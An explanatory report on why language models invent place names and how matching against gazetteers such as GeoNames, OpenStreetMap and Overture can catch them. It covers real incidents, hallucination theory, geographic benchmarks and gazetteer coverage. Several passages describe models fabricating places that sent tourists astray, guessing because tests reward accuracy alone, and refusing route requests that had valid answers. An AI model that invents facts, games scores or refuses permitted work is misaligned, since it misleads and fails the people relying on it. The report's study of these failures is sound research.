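# Grounding place names against gazetteers to stop language models inventing locations

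## Invented places and the idea of checking them against a place database

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write by predicting which words are likely to come next. They sometimes name towns, attractions, addresses or roads that do not exist, and readers cannot tell these from real ones by the wording. Researchers call such mistakes hallucinations, a general term for plausible but false output. One remedy is to connect the model to a gazetteer, a database of named places, and restrict it to places listed there. Gazetteers and the problem of matching a name in a text to the right entry are both much older than language models.

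### Three incidents

In July 2025 Tasmania Tours, a small Australian operator, published an AI-written article on its website about the seven best hot springs to visit in Tasmania in 2026, including Weldborough Hot Springs. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) describes screenshots of the article, which the company has since deleted. The article called the springs a "tranquil haven" in the forests of the island's north-east and a favourite among hikers.

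Weldborough is a real place, a former tin-mining village about 110 kilometres from Launceston. It has a hotel and a river but has never had hot springs. Kristy Probert, who owns the hotel, calls the river freezing. Most people who go in are prospectors looking for sapphires and tin, and they wear wetsuits. Probert began to get calls about the springs in September, and soon she was getting about five a day, while two or three people a day turned up at the hotel. They came to her because the article gave no directions, according to Great Walks' *Tour website's AI sends visitors to Tassie hotspots that don’t exist*. Probert told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that one group of 24 drivers from the mainland had made a detour for the springs, in an interview retold by Saueurs in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*. She offered them free beer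 all night if they found the springs.

The company's owner, Scott Hennessy, said he had outsourced the marketing to a third party that used AI. He normally reviews each post, but this one went up while he was out of the country.

The rest of the list included Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, which are real, and Liaweenee, a real place better known for a record low of −14.2°C. Nobody has published the prompt, but a plausible guess is that someone asked for seven hot springs, Tasmania did not have seven, and the model filled the gaps with the names of other Tasmanian places.

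The second case, which the BBC reported in September 2025, comes from Peru. Two tourists showed a mountain guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, their plan to hike to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. ZME Science's *Why Trusting AI to Plan Your Vacation Could Be a Total Disaster* reports that they had already spent nearly $160 getting to a rural road with no guide and no destination. Gongora Meza said the name combines two places that have nothing to do with the description. The error differs a little from the Tasmanian one, where the visitors at least reached the village in the name, and it was more dangerous. Futurism's *AI Endangering Tourists by Sending Them to Nonexistent Landmarks in Hazardous Locations* also quotes Gongora Meza's warning that a hiker who follows such a plan can end up at 4,000 metres without oxygen or a phone signal.

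In the third case, the US National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a map of the wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on 3 January 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332*). The map gave a town called "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed the larger gusts missing "Whata Bod", just to the south. Neither town exists, as Mellen reported for the Washington Post in *‘Whata Bod’*. The agency confirmed that the office had used AI to create the base map and said the map "inadvertently displayed illegible city names". The office replaced the image with one that had fewer errors but still looked AI-generated, according to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*.

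The agency's word "illegible" may be accurate. An image generator draws letters as part of the picture, so it can get their shapes roughly right and still misspell the name. The two garbled labels look a good deal like White Bird and Grangeville, real Idaho places that appear together in an alert the Missoula office issued (Weather Underground, *White Bird, ID Severe Weather Alert*, 2025). This is only a resemblance, which the agency has not confirmed. If the labels were meant to be those names, the generator misspelled real towns rather than inventing new ones. Ordinary mapping software avoids this error by copying each label exactly from a database.

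### Why likely text contains likely names

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. None of that text is labelled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) distinguishes things that follow a pattern from things that don't. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent rules, so errors in them disappear as models grow. No amount of text about other pets helps to predict a pet's birthday, because birthdays follow no such rule.

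Place names are very regular in form. Many real hot springs are named after the nearest settlement, so "Weldborough Hot Springs" is a well-formed name. But the naming pattern gives no information about whether Weldborough has warm water. A model that has learned the pattern well and the fact poorly will produce plausible names for places that may not exist.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made this argument precise. They assume that every training text is true, which is generous, and divide all plausible statements into a valid set *V* and a set of errors *E*. They then imagine a sorting test on a half-and-half mix of true statements and random errors. The model's own probabilities do the sorting: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Write err_sort for the share of statements that this procedure puts in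 the wrong pile, and err for the share of false statements in what the model generates. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is small whenever there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday, which has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. When both are small, the model must generate falsehoods at a rate of at least about twice its sorting error. Kalai and colleagues also recover an earlier result for facts with no pattern behind them, which is that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training text.

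Their examples are birthdays and dissertation titles, so applying the result to places is an inference. It seems safe for small places, but less so for a city like Paris. A trailhead or village shop mentioned on a single web page is the sort of detail the result describes, and a model could attach about as many false names to a stretch of rural Tasmania as there are villages, creeks and hills in it.

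The bound applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Later training could in principle teach it to abstain, which for places means declining to name or locate one when the evidence is too weak. This has only partly worked, which OpenAI attributes to most tests scoring models on accuracy alone. A guess sometimes earns a point and an abstention never does, so developers who optimize for test scores end up with models that guess.

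Models can also answer wrongly when they have the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist it was. Models often chose wrongly even when they correctly answered a direct question about the deciding fact. The researchers attribute this to frequent associations, which can outweigh rarer facts that the model also has. They did not test places, but their result makes it conceivable that a model would correctly deny that Weldborough has hot springs when asked directly, yet include them when asked to list seven hot springs.

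Some evidence suggests that models also have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined small models from Google's Gemma 2 family with a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. Some features became active almost only on names the model could recall facts about, and others almost only on names it could not. The same features worked for basketball players, films, songs and cities: "San Francisco" activated a "known" feature and "Anthon" an "unknown" one. Turning up the "unknown" feature made the smaller model refuse nearly every question, while turning up the "known" feature made it invent details about a player who does not exist. Anthropic later described a related mechanism, a default refusal that switches off when a name is familiar. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists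 expose how AI actually thinks*, a model can hallucinate when it recognises a name but has no specific knowledge about it.

This is a problem for places because invented place names tend to consist of familiar parts. In both lines of work, the name also comes from the person asking, whereas in the Weldborough article the model supplied it. Models can easily make up such names. For example, the prompts in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of how often models get places wrong, include a request for five false names modelled on a list of real ones.

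### Four kinds of error

"The AI got the place wrong" can mean several things, and a database lookup helps with some of them much more than with others.

- The place does not exist. The Sacred Canyon of Humantay is the clearest example. A lookup of the name should come back empty.
- The place exists, but somewhere else. Layla, a travel-planning app, once put an Eiffel Tower in Beijing, according to ZME Science. A search for the name alone succeeds here, and only a comparison of locations exposes the mistake.
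- The place is real and in the right location, but something else about it is false. ChatGPT gave a traveller named Dana Yao 17:30 as the time of the last ropeway down from Mount Misen in Japan. The ropeway had already closed, and she was stuck at the top. An AI tool sent another family to Laurel Falls in the Smoky Mountains, where the trail had been shut for 18 months. A database catches this kind of error only if it stores the attribute in question and someone keeps it up to date.
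- Both places are real, but the connection between them is false. ZME Science mentions "short walks" that turn out to be miles long, and a skier in Japan who stood in the snow because the buses did not run as ChatGPT had indicated. A purer example would be a road between two towns that no road joins. No single database entry can settle such a claim. It takes a calculation over a road network or a timetable.

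The borders between these categories are not sharp. "Visit Weldborough Hot Springs" names a place that does not exist, while "Weldborough has hot springs" attaches a false attribute to a place that does. Either sentence could send a traveller looking for hot springs that aren't there, but a program that only looks up names might catch the first and will pass the second, because Weldborough is a real place in Tasmania.

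### From a name to a record

A toponym is a place name as it appears in a text. A gazetteer holds one record for each place, typically giving an identifier, the place's names, its type (city, lake, park) and its location. Checking a toponym means matching it to its record. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (Horde-Vo, Duckham and He, 2026) uses "Sydney" as its example of an ambiguous name.

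The first step, toponym recognition, is to find the place names in a text. This is easy in "We drove from Halifax to Sydney and stayed two nights" and harder in "Sydney drove us to Halifax", where "Sydney" is a person.

The next step is to search the gazetteer for "Sydney". The search returns candidates, which are records that might be the intended place, such as the Australian city and the town in Nova Scotia, Canada. The results depend heavily on how the search compares names. Horde-Vo and colleagues give the example of "Opera House", which a search on spelling alone can match to the Royal Opera House in London when the writer meant the one in Sydney. Linking a name to the record of a different place in this way is called a false match.

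Then comes disambiguation, the choice among places that share a name. Halifax is also in Nova Scotia, and nobody drives from there to Australia, so the Canadian record is the better choice. (Halifax is ambiguous too, since there is one in England, and a careful system would settle the two names together.) The full task of linking a name to one record or one location is toponym resolution. Horde-Vo and colleagues write their version of it as

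p̂ = argmax Rel([t, T], p), taken over all p in P

where t is the toponym, T the text around it, P the set of candidate records and Rel a score for how well a record fits. The system takes the record with the highest score.

Once a record is chosen, the model can write its answer from that record. It takes the coordinates from the gazetteer, and a program can compute the distance to Halifax from the two records, so neither figure depends on what the model learned in training. Grounding means making a model's statements depend on records or computations outside the model. A system can look places up before the model writes, or it can extract the names from a finished draft and check each one.

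Some record always has the highest score, so the formula will return one even for an invented name, probably for a real place with a similar name. A system meant to catch inventions therefore needs a further rule, such as a minimum score below which it accepts no candidate. When no candidate is accepted, the system can abstain or back off to a larger area that it can resolve, such as "Sydney" for a café in Sydney that the gazetteer lacks. Horde-Vo and colleagues build backing off into their task, with the parent area standing in for a missing place. This is sensible when the place is real, but it can do harm when the place is invented, because the false name now comes with a true location. A name like Weldborough Hot Springs is prone to this problem because half of it is real.

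When a search returns nothing, the system usually cannot tell whether the place is invented, like the Sacred Canyon of Humantay, or real but missing from the gazetteer, like a café that opened last month. An empty result is stronger evidence of invention when the gazetteer has better coverage, meaning that it lists a larger share of the real places of that kind in that region.

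## What models know about places without map data

An ungrounded model answers only from what it learned in training. Its error rate is the baseline for judging what a gazetteer adds. Some researchers measure it with multiple-choice questions about real and invented places. Others let models name places freely and check the names against a database. The two methods give rather different results, so it matters which one produced a given figure.

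### A multiple-choice test from map data

GeoHaluBench, the benchmark in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, is a multiple-choice test. Its makers first built a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. They filled it automatically from OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, and Foursquare's open list of places. The graph holds points of interest (small named places such as shops and parks), larger areas such as a campus, and roads. Its relations include which points lie in which areas, which places are near each other and which roads meet. It also stores each point's address and category, each area's size and land use, and each road's length.

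From this graph the researchers generated 21 tasks and 2,100 questions per city. Each wrong option stands for a particular kind of error. One question asks which of these is a point of interest in Beijing:

- Silver Spoon Cafe
- Haidian Library
- None of the other options

Haidian Library is the correct answer. Choosing the café counts as fabrication, because the name is made up. Choosing "None of the other options" counts as omission, because it misses a real place. Questions about relations follow the same pattern. In questions about attributes, the wrong options are values far from the true one, and choosing one counts as attribute confusion.

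The false names came from a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the researchers removed any that appeared in the graph.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest for Beijing, averaging 0.50 across entities, relations and attributes, while random guessing scored 0.36. The researchers refer to 20 models, but their ranking lists 19 models plus random guessing. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models know.

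The ranking is also strange because Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B came ninth, five places above Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 800 times its size. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small did worse than random guessing. This may be partly because "None of the other options" is never the correct answer in this design, so a model loses a point whenever it picks that option because the names are unfamiliar. A model with no knowledge of Beijing would get half of the questions like the Haidian Library one right by always picking one of the two names, while the best score any model achieved on entities was 0.48. The researchers found that Qwen models between 3 and 32 billion parameters made more omission errors than the smallest ones, which fits this explanation.

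Omission outweighed fabrication overall, and the researchers conclude that the errors came mainly from a lack of knowledge rather than a tendency to make things up, though the Llama models, especially the smaller ones, leaned more towards fabrication. That conclusion holds for the test but does not carry over easily to ordinary use. Someone who asks a chatbot for seven hot springs does not offer it a "none" option, and picking a false name from a list is different from inventing one. A model might accept "Silver Spoon Cafe" when it sees the name but never produce it unprompted. The reverse could also happen, as with the hot springs at Weldborough.

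The other limit is that some of the false names may belong to real places. The researchers took absence from their graph as proof that a place does not exist, but Beijing has many cafés, and one could well be called Silver Spoon. In that case the question has two right answers, and a model that picks the café loses a point.

### Names that models write themselves

A more recent experiment, *CRAFT* (Elmahallawy and Eldawy, 2026), gives some idea of how often a place's absence from a map is misleading. The researchers built a route planner and compared it with plain language models, which had to name stops in Southern California from memory, each with an address and a type. They used Google Places, a commercial place database, to check whether each named business existed, was at the stated address and was the right type.

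For the two commercial models tested, 51.8% and 59.9% of stops matched a real place in the study's OpenStreetMap data, compared with 24.1% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Another 5–10% of stops were real and correctly located but missing from that data, so about a tenth to a quarter of the commercial models' unmatched stops were genuine. GeoHaluBench's graph also includes Foursquare places, so it should leave out fewer real places, but it is unlikely to include them all.

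The remaining failures included real places, since a real restaurant with a wrong address also fails this test. Most of gpt-oss-20b's failures were stops whose address Google could not confirm or that were far from where the model put them.

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) ran a much larger test in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*. They asked five models for ten restaurants near each of 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They repeated each request for 320 made-up users who differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived nearby or were visiting. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's name and coordinates and asked only for restaurant names.

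A program then compared each name with the restaurants listed near that neighbourhood in a database merged from SafeGraph and Foursquare. It converted names into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for more similar texts, and accepted a match only when the similarity was at least 0.9 and the restaurant was close enough to the neighbourhood's centre. On average, 31.1% of the names had no match.

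Newer models did better, with the rate falling from 35.2% for GPT-4o-mini to 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of the five models was its developer's strongest, so the best systems may invent less. Web search lowered GPT-6 Luna's rate significantly in only two of the five cities.

These percentages need some care, for several reasons:

- An unmatched name may belong to a restaurant that opened after the researchers obtained their listings in 2024, or to a real one in another part of the city.
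- The rate counts each different name once. A real favourite that a model recommends to 300 users weighs the same as an odd name it produces for a single user, so someone who asks once may well see a smaller share of false names.
- False matches between invented names and similarly named real restaurants would make the rate too low.

Chen and colleagues addressed the first of these by matching the names again, using listings from 2026. The new rates for each neighbourhood had a correlation of 0.986 with the old ones, which is good evidence that the same neighbourhoods come out worst whichever listings one uses. It is weaker evidence for the 31% figure, since the correlation would be just as high if every neighbourhood's rate had fallen by ten points. Roughly a quarter seems a fair estimate for the newer models, for restaurants in large American cities, but the true share of invented places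 could be noticeably lower.

When models wrote freely in the same experiment, on average 94.2% of the real restaurants around a neighbourhood never appeared in a model's answers to any of the 320 users. These omissions matter to the restaurants, but they make little difference to a visitor who wanted ten places to eat. A single invented restaurant can waste that visitor's evening. GeoHaluBench adds up omissions and fabrications as equal errors, which hides the difference that matters most to a traveller.

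### When a refusal counts as an error

GeoHaluBench also has a version with an extra option, "Cannot Determine". Models that often chose it fell in the ranking, and models that rarely chose it rose. The ranking uses plain accuracy, so a refusal scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. The lower rankings therefore don't show that cautious models know less.

The overall scores for Beijing, averaged here from the task-level results for the second version, make the effect visible:

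| Model | Without "Cannot Determine" | With "Cannot Determine" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Random guessing | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Mistral Small's score of 0.05 is far below what blind guessing achieves. Ignorance alone would not produce such a low score, but frequent refusals counted as errors would. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model scored highest, and its score hardly changed when the new option was added. That score probably reflects continued guessing, since the model is unlikely to have more knowledge of Beijing than Gemini or GPT-4o.

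Accuracy over all questions counts a declined question the same as a wrong answer. Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. One answers them all and gets 50 right, while the other answers 40, gets 36 right and declines the rest. The first has the higher accuracy, 0.50 to 0.36, but it gave 50 wrong answers and the second gave only 4. The second would be more useful to someone about to drive to a trailhead. Judging whether a model refuses well requires knowing how accurate it is when it answers and whether it would have got the refused questions wrong.

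Models sometimes refuse requests that have valid answers. In the route-planning test by Elmahallawy and Eldawy, gpt-oss-20b returned no route for 453 of 1,000 requests, though a valid route existed for 415 of those. But it also correctly returned no route for 38 of the 50 requests that had no valid answer, while the two commercial models together did so for only one. GeoHaluBench recommends that developers neither forbid abstention nor force it. This report later discusses when a system should abstain if it has a lookup to base the decision on.

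### Training as an alternative to lookup

Further training might give models the knowledge of places they lack. A trained model can answer without a database, which makes it cheaper and faster to run. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes one such training method, DynamicKTO.

It extends Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method inspired by the two psychologists' model of how people value gains and losses. KTO trains a model on individual answers labelled good or bad. For example, one training item pairs a question about the category of a ramen restaurant in Beijing with the answer "Noodle Restaurant" and the label "factual". Another pairs the same question with "Fast Food Restaurant" and the label "hallucinated". Training should make the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

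Write x for the question and y for the answer. The starting point is how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

r = log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the original model. The value of an answer is then

v(x, y) = λ_D · σ(β(x) · (r − z₀)) if the answer is factual

v(x, y) = λ_U · σ(β(x) · (z₀ − r)) if the answer is hallucinated

and training minimizes the average of λ_y − v(x, y). The term z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the original, which gives r something to compare with. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the λ terms are weights for the two kinds of answer. A factual answer gains value as r rises above z₀, and a hallucinated one gains value as r falls below it.

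The remaining term, β, controls how far training can move the model from the original. The larger β is, the sooner v levels off as r grows, and the closer the model stays to where it began. Ordinary KTO uses one β for everything, while DynamicKTO uses 0.1 for entities, 0.3 for relations and 0.5 for attributes. The researchers chose this order because the original model had the most trouble telling true from false statements about entities and the least trouble with attributes.

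On the version of the test with a "Cannot Determine" option, DynamicKTO raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for Beijing from 0.35 to 0.49. The model's score on attributes improved most, from 0.28 to 0.46, and its score on entities rose from 0.41 to 0.57. The best result with ordinary KTO was 0.37, and the strongest rival method reached 0.41. Conventional fine-tuning on facts about cities left the overall score at 0.35.

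It is less clear what the model learned. The researchers made sure that no training item was identical to a test question, but both sets come from the same graph, and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the false names in both. The model may have learned facts about places that recur in different questions. It may also have learned to recognise the style of Llama's invented names, which would raise its score on this test without helping a traveller. Testing the trained model on false names from another source would help to distinguish between these explanations.

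The scoring also complicates the results. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.18 to 0.24 with the same training, but it had scored 0.39 on the version without a refusal option, so its gain could come from refusing less often.

The training also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge across many subjects, from 69.2 to 63.8, whereas ordinary KTO lowered it only to 69.0. Scores for following instructions and for reasoning fell by about one point each. The researchers describe the loss as acceptable, but a five-point drop in general knowledge is large for a model that still gets half of the questions about one city wrong. The model's knowledge of places also goes out of date, because adding a new café requires another round of training.

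Supplying the data with the question worked far better in the restaurant experiment. When Chen and colleagues gave each model a list of 100 real restaurants and told it to choose ten, the share of unmatched names fell to 0.0%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with DynamicKTO, and choosing from a ready-made list is about the easiest form of grounding. Still, the gap is large enough to make lookup the more promising remedy for invented names.

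### Where models know less

Most research finds that models know rich and much-visited places best, but GeoHaluBench is weaker evidence for this than it suggests. It tested seven models on Beijing, London and New York, and all seven did best in New York. It then added Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, in Bolivia, and reports lower results there. Every model did score lower in these cities than in New York, but the scores were often no lower than in Beijing. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.45 in Beijing, 0.47 in Kabul and 0.48 in Sucre, and two of the larger Llama models show the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3 did better in all three added cities than in London.

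One possible reason is that the questions come from the map. If volunteers have mapped only the better-known places in Kabul, the test will leave out the places a model is least likely to know. False names may also be easier to spot in some cities than in others.

Stillman and Kruspe, in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using random coordinates. They picked 20 points on land in each of 177 countries and asked four older open models which country each point was in. The most accurate, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, got an average of 13.3 out of 20 right for countries in Europe, 10.1 in North America, 7.9 in Asia and 3.3 in Africa. It usually gave the right continent for African points (15.7 out of 20), so it could locate them roughly but not precisely. They told the models to answer "not available" if they did not know, but for every model, fewer than 2% of answers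 were missing or unusable. Naming a country from coordinates is an unusual task, though, and provides little direct evidence about invented names.

Newer and larger tests give similar results. *UrbanGeoEval* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports "severe geographic biases" among 18 models at the scale of single cities. The restaurant experiment found differences even within cities. In New York, unmatched names were rarest in Manhattan and more common in several outlying neighbourhoods. Across all five cities, unmatched names were more common where restaurants had fewer visitors and online reviews, and where fewer residents had degrees. This would be expected if models do worst on facts that seldom appear in their training text. However, after Chen and colleagues allowed for the other factors, richer neighbourhoods had slightly more unmatched names. They suggest that these areas have more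 small, niche restaurants that locals know well but that are rarely mentioned online.

Lack of knowledge may not fully explain why models tend to do worse on low-income countries. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) contains 46,060 questions about distances, directions and other spatial relations in 201 countries and territories, and reports results for nine models. Most of the models did worse on low-income countries than on richer ones when they answered from memory. When the researchers put the relevant facts into the prompt, all nine did, and the gap grew. The mix of questions may account for some of this, since one of the three databases used to write them draws mainly on American sources. But if the gap is real, supplying correct records will help users in rich countries more than users in poor ones, even where the records are equally good.

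## What gazetteers contain, miss and get wrong

Giving a model gazetteer records helps only where the records exist and are correct. No gazetteer lists every place, and what each one leaves out depends largely on who maintains it and why.

### One record, field by field

GeoNames, a free worldwide gazetteer, has a record for Medan, a large city on the Indonesian island of Sumatra. The values below come from a public copy of the database, Linked Data Fragments' *Matches in GeoNames for { ?s ?p ?o. }*.

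| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 1214520 | The number of this record |
| Name | Medan | The main name |
| Alternative names | Medana, Medanas, Медан, メダン and others | Other spellings, languages and scripts |
| Type | P.PPLA | A populated place that is the seat of a province |
| Coordinates | 3.58333, 98.66667 | Degrees north and east |
| Parent areas | 1213642, 1643084 | The records for the province and for Indonesia |
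| Population | 1,750,971 | |

The coordinates look more exact than they are. They convert to exactly 3°35′ north and 98°40′ east, so somebody probably rounded or truncated them to whole minutes. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres. An error of that size hardly matters for a city of nearly two million people, but it could put a trailhead on the wrong side of a valley.

A single point also can't show how far a city extends. GADM, a database of administrative areas, stores boundaries instead, so a program can test whether a hotel lies inside the city. The Geographic Names Information System (GNIS), the US government's database of domestic place names, records a river at the coordinates of its mouth and a mountain at those of its highest point, according to the US Geological Survey's *What is the Geographic Names Information System (GNIS)?* A program that measures the distance from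 a town to a long river might therefore be wrong by hundreds of kilometres, even if both records are correct.

GeoNames does not give the source of each record, which makes it hard to judge how far to trust one. Other databases do, including the one from Overture Maps Foundation, a consortium that publishes open map data. Marksblogg shows an Overture record for a café. The record came from Meta, which last updated it on 1 December 2025. It lists the café as open but gives it a confidence score of 0.32. Overture's *Places Guide* explains that the score runs from 0 to 1 and concerns only whether the place exists, so a score of 0.32 means Overture has some doubt that the café exists.

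### What the main databases are for

| Database | Who updates it | Main contents | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoNames | A Swiss company, from official lists and user edits | Settlements, administrative areas, natural features | Over 12 million places | Creative Commons Attribution |
| OpenStreetMap | Volunteers | Roads, buildings, shops, paths and much else | Counts map elements, not places | Open Database License |
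| Wikidata | Volunteers | Facts on all subjects, including places | Counts items on every subject | Public domain (CC0) |
| GADM | Its own project, in occasional new versions | Administrative areas with boundaries | 386,735 areas in the 2018 version | Free for non-commercial use |
| GNIS | US Geological Survey and a naming board | US communities and natural features | Over 1 million places | Public domain |
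| Overture places | Member companies, in monthly releases | Businesses and other destinations | About 90 million places | Mostly permissive open licences |
| Google Maps | Google | Businesses, addresses and most other places | Over 300 million places | Commercial terms |

The GADM figure comes from UNEP/GRID-Geneva's *International Boundaries Polygons Level 1* (2018). The Google figure comes from *Maps Grounding*, which advertises a service for connecting models to Google's map data. Foursquare's open dataset is free to reuse but has fewer attributes than the version the company sells, according to *An openly available OpenStreetMap-to-Foursquare category benchmark for points of interest* (2025).

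People often call one of these databases authoritative, but the word means something different for each.

In the Geographic Names Information System (GNIS), each feature has one official name, approved by the US Board on Geographic Names, and can have any number of listed variants. The board's decisions bind only federal agencies and their contractors, and an official name does not show that a place is open or worth visiting. GNIS also no longer covers many of the places a traveller would ask about, because in 2021 the US Geological Survey removed 19 types of feature, including parks, trails, forests, bridges and churches. The Survey withholds every cave from the public as well, because federal rules forbid it to reveal the locations of caves on federal land and the database does not record which land is federal. A GNIS search for a real American cave or trail will therefore return nothing,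 however well known the place is.

OpenStreetMap relies on volunteers' observations. *Digital gazetteers*, a research review by Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones (2025), lists the advantages: local people notice changes early, know places that officials overlook and record unofficial names. But the map's quality depends on who lives nearby and takes an interest.

Overture's places mostly come from companies that track businesses. Meta supplies about 61 million of the 90 million records, and the café's identifier in Meta's data is also the number of its Facebook page. The Linux Foundation's *Overture Maps Foundation Reaches 50 Members as Industry Converges on Open Data* (2026) adds that members such as Uber and Tripadvisor contribute data such as pickups and ratings, which help show whether a place is still in use. Overture defines a place as a fixed destination that people can observe from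 public space. This excludes food carts, bus stops and cities (which Overture publishes in separate data). Only about 1% of the records fall under "Geographic Entities", so Overture may well be worse than GeoNames for finding a hot spring or a canyon, even though it is seven times the size.

The largest database, Google Places, is also the hardest to study. *A Multi-Dimensional Score for Detecting Lesser-Known Points of Interest in Mountain Regions* (2026) notes that commercial licences such as Google's rule out long-term storage and redistribution, so other researchers cannot repeat a test on the same data. Wijegunarathna and colleagues searched the literature up to 2022 and found no paper that had used Google's place data for research since Google raised its prices in 2018. Most published measurements of coverage therefore concern GeoNames and OpenStreetMap.

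### Coverage changes at borders

*A quantitative analysis of global gazetteers* (Acheson, De Sabbata and Purves, 2017) compares GeoNames with the Getty Thesaurus of Geographic Names, a gazetteer that museums use to catalogue their collections. It maps the density of all records, then of populated places, streams, mountains and hills separately. Coverage of a given type often changes sharply at a national border, even though the landscape does not. For natural features with few records, a few countries dominate the pattern.

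The probable cause is that GeoNames combines national lists, and countries list different things. In *Surveying GeoNames Gazetteer Data for the Nordic Countries*, Ahlers (2015) found 119,039 records for Norway, 8% of them for populated places, and 14,520 for Denmark, 50% of them for populated places. Denmark has fewer mountains and fjords to name, but Ahlers suspected that natural features were also missing from the Danish data. The Åland Islands, a small Finnish archipelago, had 3,234 records in GeoNames and one in the Getty thesaurus. GeoNames now lists 80,392 fourth-level administrative divisions for Indonesia, apparently imported from an official list of villages.

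Graham and De Sabbata (2016) found that GeoNames records are dense in some parts of the world and very sparse in others, a pattern related to national wealth and population, among other factors. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Mapping the GeoNames Gazetteer* concludes that opening large platforms to public contributions does not seem to have reduced this inequality.

These studies are old, and OpenStreetMap has grown a lot since. Its road coverage is now fairly good. *Building Bigraphs of the real world* (2025), a dissertation that turns the map into a mathematical model, cites research in which 77 of 185 countries had more than 95% of their streets mapped, while Afghanistan, Egypt, China and Kiribati had less than a third mapped.

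Coverage of buildings is much patchier. According to the same dissertation, OpenStreetMap has more than 80% of buildings in areas home to 16% of the world's urban population, and less than 20% in areas home to 48%. *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (2025) compared the map with building outlines that Google had detected, and found no counterpart in OpenStreetMap for 68% of Google's outlines in Nairobi, 92% in Accra and 96% in Caracas.

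A name lookup cannot find a building that is mapped only as an outline. In Cambridgeshire, England, only 70,323 of 229,595 buildings in OpenStreetMap had either a name or a full street address. The building figures therefore measure something slightly different from gazetteer coverage and probably overstate it.

To generate texts about real places for *Multilingual Synthetic Corpora for Geoparsing Using Large Language Models*, Ilyankou, Welscher and colleagues looked for OpenStreetMap features that had a name and a Wikipedia article in the local language. They sampled 200 places each in Austria and Finland but only 50 each in Belarus and Ghana, because the data were so sparse. The texts about Ghana repeatedly mentioned a few well-documented places, with the University of Ghana appearing in three of the final 43. The experiment was small and its filter demanding, but a system that recommends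 only places it can look up would narrow its suggestions in the same way.

Some remote areas are well covered. The study of lesser-known mountain places cites evidence that hikers and climbers have gradually given mountain regions high-quality coverage in OpenStreetMap. This helps with checking trailheads and huts, although it would be risky to assume that every range is covered as well. *OSM+* (2025), a dataset built from OpenStreetMap, recommends that researchers report the density of points of interest before comparing regions, and doing so would also help anyone who uses the map to check a model.

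Open data on businesses in the United States is getting close to commercial data. *Places Deep Dive* (Popovic, Piper and Weckmüller, 2026), a presentation to Overture's members, puts Overture's coverage of food and retail places at 79–89% in a limited sample. That figure is relative to commercial map services, so a café missing from both those services and Overture would not lower it. The presentation also describes benchmarks that use the raw records, before Overture merges and filters them, so the published data may cover somewhat less.

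### Small places, other names and closed doors

General gazetteers such as GeoNames leave out many places. Volunteers made GB1900, a gazetteer that tries to include everything, by transcribing the text on detailed maps of Great Britain from 1888 to 1914. Aucott and Southall, in *Locating Past Places in Britain*, report that it locates almost every farm and about half of all street names. After they removed most labels that were not place names, such as "F. P." for footpath, it still had about 1.1 million entries for Great Britain alone, while GeoNames has about 12 million for the whole world. De Sabbata and Acheson (2016) likewise found GeoNames far less detailed in Britain than the gazetteers of Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency.

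Even official mapping misses names that people use every day. In work reviewed by Wijegunarathna and colleagues, researchers searched the classified-advertising site Gumtree for places in and around Cardiff and found about 20 names missing from an Ordnance Survey gazetteer. Some informal names, such as "Brum" for Birmingham, are just alternatives that a gazetteer can store as variants. Others, such as "Downtown Los Angeles" or "the South of France", have no agreed boundary, so choosing coordinates for them requires judgement.

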